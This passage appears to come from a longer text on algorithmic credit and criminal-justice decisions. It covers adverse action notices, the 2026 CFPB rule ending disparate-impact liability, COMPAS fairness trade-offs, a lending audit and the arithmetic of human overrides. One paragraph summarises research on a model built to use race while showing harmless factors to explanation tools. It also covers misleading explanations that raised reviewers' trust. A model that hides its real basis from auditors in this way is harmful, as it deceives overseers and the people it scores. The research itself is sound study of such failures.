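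The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons in these notices to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender also cannot simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

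But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan from a lender whose scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 200. She scores 170.

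| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| Existing debts | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 205 | 260 |

The commentary allows the lender to choose her principal reasons in two ways. It can pick the factors on which she scored furthest below people who only just passed, which puts length of residence first, at 25 points behind, and length of credit history second, at 15. Or it can compare her with all applicants, which puts credit history first, at 40 points behind, and residence second, at 30. Both lists are accurate, but they would lead an applicant to different conclusions about what to work on.

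A loan applicant's notice contains the phrases "length of residence" and "length of credit history". She has lived at the same address for nine years, so the first phrase puzzles her. The lender's file lists eight months at that address, but the notice doesn't have to include that figure.

If a lender uses both a credit score and a loan officer's assessment, its reasons for refusing a loan must come from the stage the applicant failed. When the score falls into a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the CFPB requires reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. The applicant may therefore learn what the officer held against her, but she cannot tell how carefully the officer read the file.

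European law now entitles some people to a more useful answer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked the agency for an explanation, the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

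The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. An agency that believes the explanation would give away a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, and leave that body to weigh the two sides' interests.

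For the car loan, such an explanation might be that five years at her address would have raised her score by 35 points to 205. Someone who had lived there for nine years would see at once that the file was wrong.

The right covers only automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA case can include credit scores, and only one person's result. CK could learn what would have improved her own rating, but the judgment does not entitle her to find out whether the agency underrates people in her district.

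### Explanations and bad advice

Experiments on whether explanations help people reject bad advice have been rather discouraging, although a loan officer who sees an explanation next to each score ought to be in a better position than the applicant. The officer has the whole file and has seen hundreds of others.

In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see the model's factors and weights, while others saw only its estimate. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. They were also worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake, as it did with a one-bedroom apartment that had three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's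 unusual features.

In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People using the system did no better with explanations than when it showed only its confidence level.

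A likely reason is that most explanations give people reasons to believe an answer but no way to check it. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford looked for an exception and found one in a maze task. Their system recommended an exit and explained its choice by tracing the route. When the maze was hard, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, since following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze.

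Reviewers can only sometimes use an explanation to check a risk score. If the explanation lists three missed hearings, a judge can check that number against the file, but the file can't confirm that the defendant will miss the next hearing. Explanations should therefore help judges catch false records more than bad predictions, provided they have the file and take the time to look.

Explanations can also be false. Many explanation tools work by repeatedly making small changes to a case and recording how the model's output changes. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used only race to classify real people in the COMPAS data but used harmless factors on the artificial cases that such tools generate. The tools then listed harmless factors as the important ones. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed misleading explanations of a bail model to people with a background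 in law and criminal justice. The participants were far more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender, which the model was using.

None of these experiments involved real judges or loan officers deciding real cases. Many of the participants worked online for small payments, and an experienced loan officer may well know more about unusual loan applications than they knew about unusual apartments. But the results undermine the assumption that a reviewer who sees the reasons for a score will catch its mistakes. Anyone who relies on explanations to catch mistakes should have to test them with the people who will use them.

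### A disparity that federal credit law no longer condemns

A fault may break no rule even when someone has found and understood it. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a decision rule that does not mention the group. For example, a lender that gives points for length of residence may refuse many more Black applicants than white ones without considering race.

From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", as a possible violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could defend a practice that met a legitimate business need if less disparate means could not reasonably meet that need as well. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the test from 21 July. Under that rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral factor is unlawful only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy,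 intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

Lenders must still give reasons for adverse decisions. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, lists adverse action notices and record-keeping among the provisions that the change left untouched. The CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action. So a woman refused a car loan in December 2026 is entitled to the same notice as one refused in June. But if she suspects that "length of residence" works against Black applicants in general, Regulation B no longer supports a claim unless she can show intent.

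The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the statute. The Act makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. It has no phrase about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court relied on in 2015 when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Regulation B originally relied on congressional reports instead, including a 1976 Senate report which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that the reports support considering effects but holds that they cannot make up for what is missing from the text.

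The Bureau also objects to disparate-impact liability on principle. A lender that fears liability for unequal results may adjust its policies by race to even them out, which the Bureau thinks could violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal raised the concern that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Bureau answered that intentionally using proxies to discriminate remains illegal, and that the effects test might discourage lenders from using AI models that could widen access to credit. It added that if the Act does not cover neutral policies with unequal effects, that was Congress's choice.

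The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs read the same words differently. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they point out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Congress passed the credit law three years later, and the Senate report of 1976 cited *Griggs*. Bills to limit the law to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, and federal agencies had accepted the effects test for decades. The plaintiffs also object to the 32-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, and argue that the Bureau did not carry out required analyses of the effect on small businesses.

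The wording of the credit law seems to favour the CFPB, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision also allowed disparate impact claims under a neighbouring section of the Fair Housing Act. That section covers real estate loans, has no phrase about effects and reads much like the credit law. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling, and that the section's exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if neutral practices can be illegal. The credit law has no such exemption. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The first two gave little analysis, and one of their decisions was later vacated on other grounds.

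A court will have to settle the question. The Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the loser to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

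The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, but for car loans and credit cards, a borrower can bring such a claim only if her state's law allows it. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. The CFPB concedes that some consumers will lose opportunities for redress and may be more likely to be refused credit or charged higher prices, but it expects the other laws to limit the harm.

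The rule may also reduce the number of faults found, because lenders have less reason to look for a disparity when finding one creates no legal duty to act on it. The CFPB predicts that lenders will spend less on testing their models for disparate impact. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell that kind of testing, and the National Fair Housing Alliance complaint alleges that they have already lost work. They have a financial interest in the lawsuit, but their account fits the Bureau's forecast.

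### Someone with the power to correct it

Disclosure has worked best on errors in credit reports. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American who finds a mistake can dispute it, and the credit bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days. In a study ordered by Congress and published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people review their reports. About 26% found at least one error that might have affected their scores. Of all participants, 13% saw their score change after they disputed errors, and 5% saw it rise enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

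Conditions favour the consumer when she disputes an error in her credit record. She knows better than anyone whether she paid a bill, nobody defends false records on principle, and the bureau has a legal duty to respond. People without a researcher's help would probably find fewer errors, but the system does correct some of them.

Rodríguez had most of these advantages. He knew the truth about his conduct in prison and could point to the wrong answer, but no comparable process forced anyone to fix it. In CK's case, an Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcement declined to act, saying the company had done enough. She had to sue again, and the dispute over a €10 phone contract reached the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

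### Three audits of one refusal

A decision process is auditable if it leaves enough records for someone else to reconstruct and examine its decisions. An auditor may ask whether the lender followed its procedure, whether the result was correct, or whether it was fair. The refused car loan shows how much the answers can differ.

An auditor can check procedure using only the lender's own records. The lender used the approved scorecard, the four entries add up to 170, and the pass mark was 200. The lender took the date of residence from the credit bureau's file, as its policy requires. A loan officer opened the application for four minutes and confirmed the refusal. The lender sent the notice on the twelfth day and gave two accurate reasons. The refusal passes, and the lender could truthfully announce that an independent audit had found no irregularities.

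The auditor has to look outside those records to find out whether the result was correct. The applicant's lease shows that she moved in nine years ago. Her landlord renumbered the flats last spring, and the credit bureau recorded a new address. With the right date, she gets 45 points for residence instead of 10, for a total of 205. The lender would have approved her under its own rules, so the refusal was incorrect.

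No auditor can establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because she never received the loan and so has no repayment record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes are visible only for people who received a loan or, in criminal justice, were released. An auditor can calculate how many approved borrowers defaulted, but can only estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

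Judging whether the refusal was fair requires information about other applicants and a standard to judge it by. Suppose the applicant is Black, and the lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The auditor replaces length of residence with a record of rent payments. The new scorecard predicts default equally well and refuses 22% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The applicant, who has never missed a month's rent, passes easily. Under the old effects test, the lender would have struggled to show a business need for the residence factor, and by that standard refusing her was unfair as well as incorrect.

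Correcting her address would get her the loan, but it would not help Black tenants who did move recently and would repay just as reliably. An auditor who checked only for false entries would report that the problem was solved.

The fairness audit is also the hardest to carry out. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race on a car loan application, so auditors have to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that lenders may keep using such estimates to test themselves. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over the other laws involved. A lender that runs the test anyway and finds the gap between 30% and 22% can now leave its scorecard unchanged without breaching Regulation B, as long as nobody intended the gap.

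## Why an accurate and fully disclosed score can still be unfair

Anyone who tests a scorecard for racial fairness must first choose what to compare. The audit of the car lender compared refusal rates. It could also have compared how often the lender turned away people who would have repaid, or how often approved borrowers defaulted. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores, as they did in a long dispute over COMPAS.

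### Two true claims about COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used the scores to decide on release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

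Any tool this imprecise will produce such pairs, so the two cases prove little on their own, and the counts behind the article matter more. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores with new arrests over the next two years and treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
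| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The opposite error, a low rating for someone who was arrested again, was much more common among white defendants.

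Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row and replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. It was defending predictive parity, which means that a high-risk label is right equally often in each group. ProPublica wanted equal error rates. Under that standard, people who will not reoffend have the same chance of a false high-risk label whatever their group, and people who will reoffend have the same chance of a false low-risk one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares predictive parity to asking what share of the people in jail are innocent, and the false positive rate to asking what share of innocent people are in jail.

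Critics have found faults in ProPublica's data, but these do not explain the gap in error rates. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters applied their two-year limit inconsistently, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates. Others objected that a score of 5 is too low to count as high risk. Chouldechova (2017) tried a stricter cut-off in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and a large gap remained.

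Both sides were therefore right about the numbers. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, then showed that Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates without giving up predictive parity, because the two groups had different base rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again.

### The arithmetic of unequal base rates

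Chouldechova's proof uses an identity that holds for any group and any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high-risk label who will reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who will reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.

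It follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1−FNR) × pN of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct labels gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 70% of the people it flags as high risk will reoffend, and it fails to flag 30% of those who will reoffend. Half of group A will reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

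| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| of whom labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| of whom labelled low risk | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| of whom labelled high risk | 150 | 60 |
| of whom labelled low risk | 350 | 740 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

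A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless member of group B. Publishing the formula does not change these numbers. Even if all 2,000 people checked their answers and point totals and found no mistake, 150 harmless people in group A would still be wrongly labeled high-risk.

The developer can shift the unfairness from one measure to another. If the developer raises the cut-off for group A until its false positive rate is also 7.5%, and the PPV stays at 70%, the tool will miss 82.5% of the people in group A who reoffend. The developer could instead aim for a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. A high-risk label would then be right 82% of the time in group A and 54% of the time in group B, so a judge who read the label the same way for both groups would be too harsh on group B.

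A more sophisticated score would face the same problem. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered scores with any number of levels and set three conditions for fairness: the score is calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. COMPAS is far from perfect, having ranked about 64% of pairs of defendants correctly in ProPublica's test.

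The difference in base rates alone accounts for much of the COMPAS gap. Putting the white base rate into the identity, with the other figures for Black defendants unchanged, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%.

This explains the gap, but the gap still does harm. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court sentences low-risk offenders to one year and high-risk offenders to three. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences would differ by two years multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. At the rates ProPublica found for COMPAS, Black offenders who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white offenders who would not reoffend.

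### When the records are part of the problem

The example assumed that we know who reoffended. Real tools are trained on arrests or convictions, and police do not catch all offenders at the same rate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana, but police arrest Black people for possession at roughly twice the rate of white people. A score can therefore predict arrests accurately and still overstate how much crime Black defendants will commit.

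Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure this effect. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate four scores from publicly described formulas, including the Public Safety Assessment's two scales for new arrests. Among people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range, which seems modest.

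But two people with the same arrest record may not have committed the same number of crimes. The researchers estimated how often an offence leads to an arrest in each group, using national surveys in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving and victims report other crimes. If the police make one arrest for every 20 offences, ten arrests imply 200 offences. The researchers assigned some of the estimated unrecorded offences to people in their sample and matched them again, this time on offences. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0% of the range.

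Those figures are rough, because they apply national surveys to a single county and nobody knows which individuals committed the unrecorded crimes. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Disclosure cannot solve the problem, because the published point tables do not show the crimes that a defendant's neighbour committed without being arrested.

Adding a variable to a model can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated people in heavily and lightly policed neighbourhoods. If two men have one arrest each, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime was more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, he is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and give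 him a higher risk score, although he is the less likely of the two to offend. A developer who only checked predictions against arrests would think that adding neighbourhood had improved the tool.

Other inputs correlate with poverty or race without anyone intending it. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education levels and whether a defendant has a job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, so they more often get points for being young. Criminal history is the most disputed input. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied about 34,000 federal offenders and attributed 66% of the racial difference in one tool's scores to criminal history. They concluded that bias was unlikely because criminal history is not a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that earlier policing helped produce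 that history. Both points can be true of the same record. A man's five convictions may be good evidence that he will offend again, even though he might have had only three if he had lived somewhere else.

A bank can also discriminate by leaving information out. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighbourhood. If 20% of borrowers of every race in a mostly Black district default, a score of 20% for everybody there is perfectly calibrated. But a nurse with a steady income and a clean credit history gets the same score as neighbours who have missed payments for years. The bank would refuse her the loan even if it published its rule.

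### Choosing what to predict

Someone first has to decide what the score should predict. COMPAS's general score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, which can include driving with an expired licence. A judge deciding whether to lock someone up is probably more worried about violence. COMPAS has a separate score for that, but only 20% of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers sometimes prefer to predict arrests for violent crimes because researchers think police bias affects them less. But these arrests are rarer, so there are fewer examples to train a model on.

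The choice can matter even more in lending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study in which Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019. The records contained lenders' decisions but not whether the applicants would have repaid, so the model learned to predict approval. Black applicants were less likely to be approved in the original data, and the model widened the racial disparity by over 13%. If lenders had turned away reliable Black applicants in the past, a more accurate version of this model would reproduce those rejections more closely.

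The objection to such a model holds even if its code has no faults. A lender could disclose the data, the method and every prediction, and the model would still predict whom lenders approved, when the lender should be asking who will repay.

### An audit of nearly 80,000 loans

Loan repayment is easier to observe than crime, at least among people who received loans. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues obtained data from a US online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human intervention. Their main analysis covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The platform's model did not use race or gender, which the law prohibits, so the auditors relied on estimates of both based on borrowers' names and addresses.

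The audit compared profits across groups, because a lender that judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match should earn about the same return on each. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So the pricing seemed to favour men and Black borrowers, and women paid more than their risk warranted.

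Caution about risk doesn't seem to explain the gaps. A cautious lender might accept a lower return from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. The gaps also remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what would have happened if everybody had accepted their first offer, which suggests that they didn't arise just because these borrowers shopped around more and took only the best offers.

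That left the risk estimates to examine. The platform would not share its score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs, again without race or gender. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. To check the real system, the researchers compared borrowers who were paying the same interest rate. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, as would be expected if the platform's score had the same fault.

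Adding race and gender to the model fixed the calibration but raised the AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, only from 0.665 to 0.667. An auditor who looked at accuracy alone would therefore have missed the problem. But the researchers estimated that the change would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women, lower them by 3 points for Black applicants, and raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points.

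The platform could not lawfully make this correction, because credit law forbids lenders to use race or gender to decide whom to approve or what to charge. The rule dates from a time when the main worry was prejudiced loan officers. When lenders use a statistical model instead, the rule leaves women paying for predicted defaults that mostly do not happen. The CFPB dropped the effects test in July 2026, so federal credit rules also give women no claim over the unintended overcharge.

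The argument from calibration supports the correction for women and the correction for Black borrowers equally. Supporting the first and opposing the second requires another reason, such as the effect of past discrimination on Black families' wealth. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from friends and relatives when money runs short. If that is the cause, Black borrowers would pay more under the corrected model because they have less of this help.

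The audit covers only one platform and can detect unfair prices but not unfair refusals. A lender that turned away Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass.

### Which measure should govern

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then using one cut-off for everybody. Under this rule, two defendants with a 40% risk get the same decision whatever their race. They object to equal error rates mainly because a court can usually achieve them only by treating similar people differently. To reduce false positives in group A, a judge might have to release a member of that group with a 60% risk while detaining a member of group B with a 50% risk.

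Error rates also depend on who else comes before the court. Suppose police arrest another 500 harmless people from group A on trivial charges, and the tool rates all of them as low risk. Group A's false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, because the same 150 false positives are now spread over 1,000 harmless people instead of 500. Nobody in the original group is treated any better, and 500 more people have been arrested. This is a reason to hesitate before using the false positive rate as a target.

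*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical defence of calibration, adds that a well-chosen cut-off already balances the harm of needless detention against the harm of crime, so moving it to equalise false positive rates must increase the total harm from errors. The paper does not treat calibration as sufficient for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree, and give the example of a redlining bank whose scores are calibrated. They also accept that biased arrest data can distort risk estimates, and that a lender might have good reasons to set different standards for different groups if this improved the distribution of wealth in the long run.

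*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) takes the other side. It imagines a judge whose scores are miscalibrated between men and women but have equal error rates, and argues that neither group suffers wrongful discrimination if the average expected harm from the judge's decisions is the same for both. This argument works only because the example assumes that the decisions affect nobody except the defendants. Real bail decisions also affect future victims. A man in jail may also not be reassured that the average expected harm is equal for men and women if a woman with a higher risk is at home.

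Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think many people overstate the risk that making a tool fairer will mean releasing more dangerous people. They give two reasons. First, Emily Black and colleagues argue that there are almost always several equally accurate models for a given problem, so a developer can look for one that discriminates less. Second, critics measure accuracy against arrest records. If police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts fewer arrests among them will look less accurate even if it predicts crime better.

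Their own experiment gives little support to the first reason. They adjusted a model of the COMPAS data until it rated similar shares of Black people and everyone else as low risk. Accuracy on the recorded outcome fell by about 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else, and across the models they tried, those with smaller gaps between the groups tended to be less accurate. So they have to rely on the second reason and argue that most of this loss is an illusion. They may be right, but the data cannot confirm it because nobody recorded who actually committed crimes. Equalizing the ratings would exactly correct the bias in arrests only if the groups offended at equal rates.

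Much of the disagreement depends on those unobserved rates. If the gap in arrests came entirely from policing, the true base rates would be equal, and the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved would disappear for offending, the outcome that matters. If the true rates differ, even because of poverty or past discrimination, some conflict remains. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai see no good evidence that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate, while the surveys that Zilka and colleagues used suggest that at least part of the gap comes from unequal arrest rates.

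The case for calibrated scores and a single cut-off therefore seems strongest where records are reliable, as with defaults on existing loans. It is much weaker for a score that predicts arrests for minor drug offences, where people with "similar risk" may only be similarly likely to encounter the police.

### Why a reviewer cannot fix this case by case

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the conflict applies equally when people assign the risk scores. A judge who ignores groups and decides each case on its merits does not avoid it, because the judge's decisions still produce a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each group, whether or not anyone calculates them.

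Suppose a judge knows that too many people in group A who will not reoffend get a high-risk label. Of the 500 people with that label, 150 will not reoffend, but she cannot tell from the score which ones. If she releases 100 of the 500 at random, she can expect to free 30 people who will not reoffend and 70 who will. This would lower group A's false positive rate from 30% to 24% but raise its false negative rate from 30% to 44%. To lower the false positive rate to group B's 7.5%, she would have to release 375 people, about 262 of whom would reoffend.

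She can do better if she has information that the tool lacks. Suppose the files reveal wrong entries or a new job, and 60 of the 100 people she releases would not reoffend. The false positive rate then falls to 18%, and 78% of the people she still treats as high risk will reoffend. This improvement is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it does not make the groups equal on every measure. Group A's false positive rate is still more than twice group B's, its false negative rate has risen to 38%, and a high-risk decision is now more reliable for group A than for group B.

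The judge also cannot monitor any of this from the bench. She sees one defendant at a time, seldom learns what happens to the people she releases, and never learns what the people she detained would have done. If she tried to balance the rates by using a more lenient cut-off for Black defendants, she would be explicitly deciding by race, which American courts treat as presumptively suspect. Her overrides may also create a new disparity if she gives some groups the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

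Two judges in the same court may have different ideas of fairness. One might release members of group A more readily to reduce false positives in that group, while the other applies the same cut-off to everyone. Two defendants from group A with identical records and scores could then get different decisions depending on the judge, and the court as a whole would satisfy neither standard.

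## When overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse

A judge who overrides a recommendation may correct a mistake or introduce one. Whether her overrides do more good than harm depends on how often the recommendations are wrong and how well she can tell which ones are wrong.

### Errors fixed and errors made

Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer, such as release or detain, so that each recommendation is either right or wrong. Three shares then describe the outcome:

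- e is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- h is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns.
- f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns.

With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong recommendation always fixes an error and overturning a right one always makes an error. In N cases, the reviewer fixes h × eN errors and makes f × (1−e)N new ones. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if he is greater than f(1−e). Dividing both sides by fe gives:

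h/f > (1−e)/e

Put another way, more than half of all overrides have to be right.

If a tool is wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases, it makes 200 wrong recommendations and 800 right ones. Overrides then reduce the number of errors only if the reviewer overturns wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones. If the tool is wrong in only 5% of cases, the reviewer has to overturn wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate of right ones.

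| e | h | f | Errors fixed | Errors made | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 60 | 80 | 220 |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 15 | about 48 | about 83 |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 15 | about 10 | about 45 |

The reviewer in the top row has some skill, since she is three times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. She still raises the number of errors from 200 to 220, because right recommendations are so much more common that she overturns more of them than wrong ones.

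The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in the second and third rows, but the tool is better in the third. She removes 20 errors when working with the weaker tool and adds about 33 when working with the better one. Total errors still fall from 180 to 83, but the court would make fewer by using the better tool without her. A reviewer therefore needs to be more selective about overriding a better tool.

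Tools in criminal justice are far less than 95% accurate. The tool in the Virginia example classified 66% of offenders correctly, so a reviewer would need to be only about twice as likely to override a wrong classification as a correct one for overrides to improve accuracy. But the tool is often wrong partly because reoffending is hard to predict, for the reviewer as well as the tool.

### Unequal costs and unequal leniency

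These counts treat all errors as equally bad, and few judges would agree. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to detain, so every override releases somebody. A reviewer fixes an error when she releases someone who would have done no harm, and makes one when she releases someone who commits a crime. If the court thinks releasing someone who commits a crime is twice as bad as detaining someone harmless, the required ratio doubles from 4 to 8. Even the reviewer in the second row then does more harm than good, because her 40 mistakes count as 80 against the 60 errors she fixed.

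If the court instead thinks that needless detention is twice as bad, the ratio falls to 2. The reviewer in the top row, who made more errors than she fixed, now does more good than harm, by 120 to 80. In general, the ratio is (1−e)/e multiplied by the harm of an error made divided by the harm of an error fixed. Two people who agree on the facts of a judge's record can therefore disagree about whether her overrides helped, because they weigh the two kinds of error differently.

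A total also doesn't show who received the leniency. For example, a judge might see two groups of 100 people, all with the same high-risk score and all recommended for detention. If the judge releases 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second, 60 and 80 remain in jail. The judge's decisions created that gap, since everyone had the same score.

She might have had good reasons, for instance if more people in the first group had a place in a drug treatment programme. But suppose that half of each group would reoffend and she cannot tell which half. She then detains about 30 people from the first group and 40 from the second who would not have reoffended. Her overrides correct as many errors as they introduce, so the total is the same as if she had followed every recommendation, and an auditor who checked only accuracy would not detect the difference between the groups.

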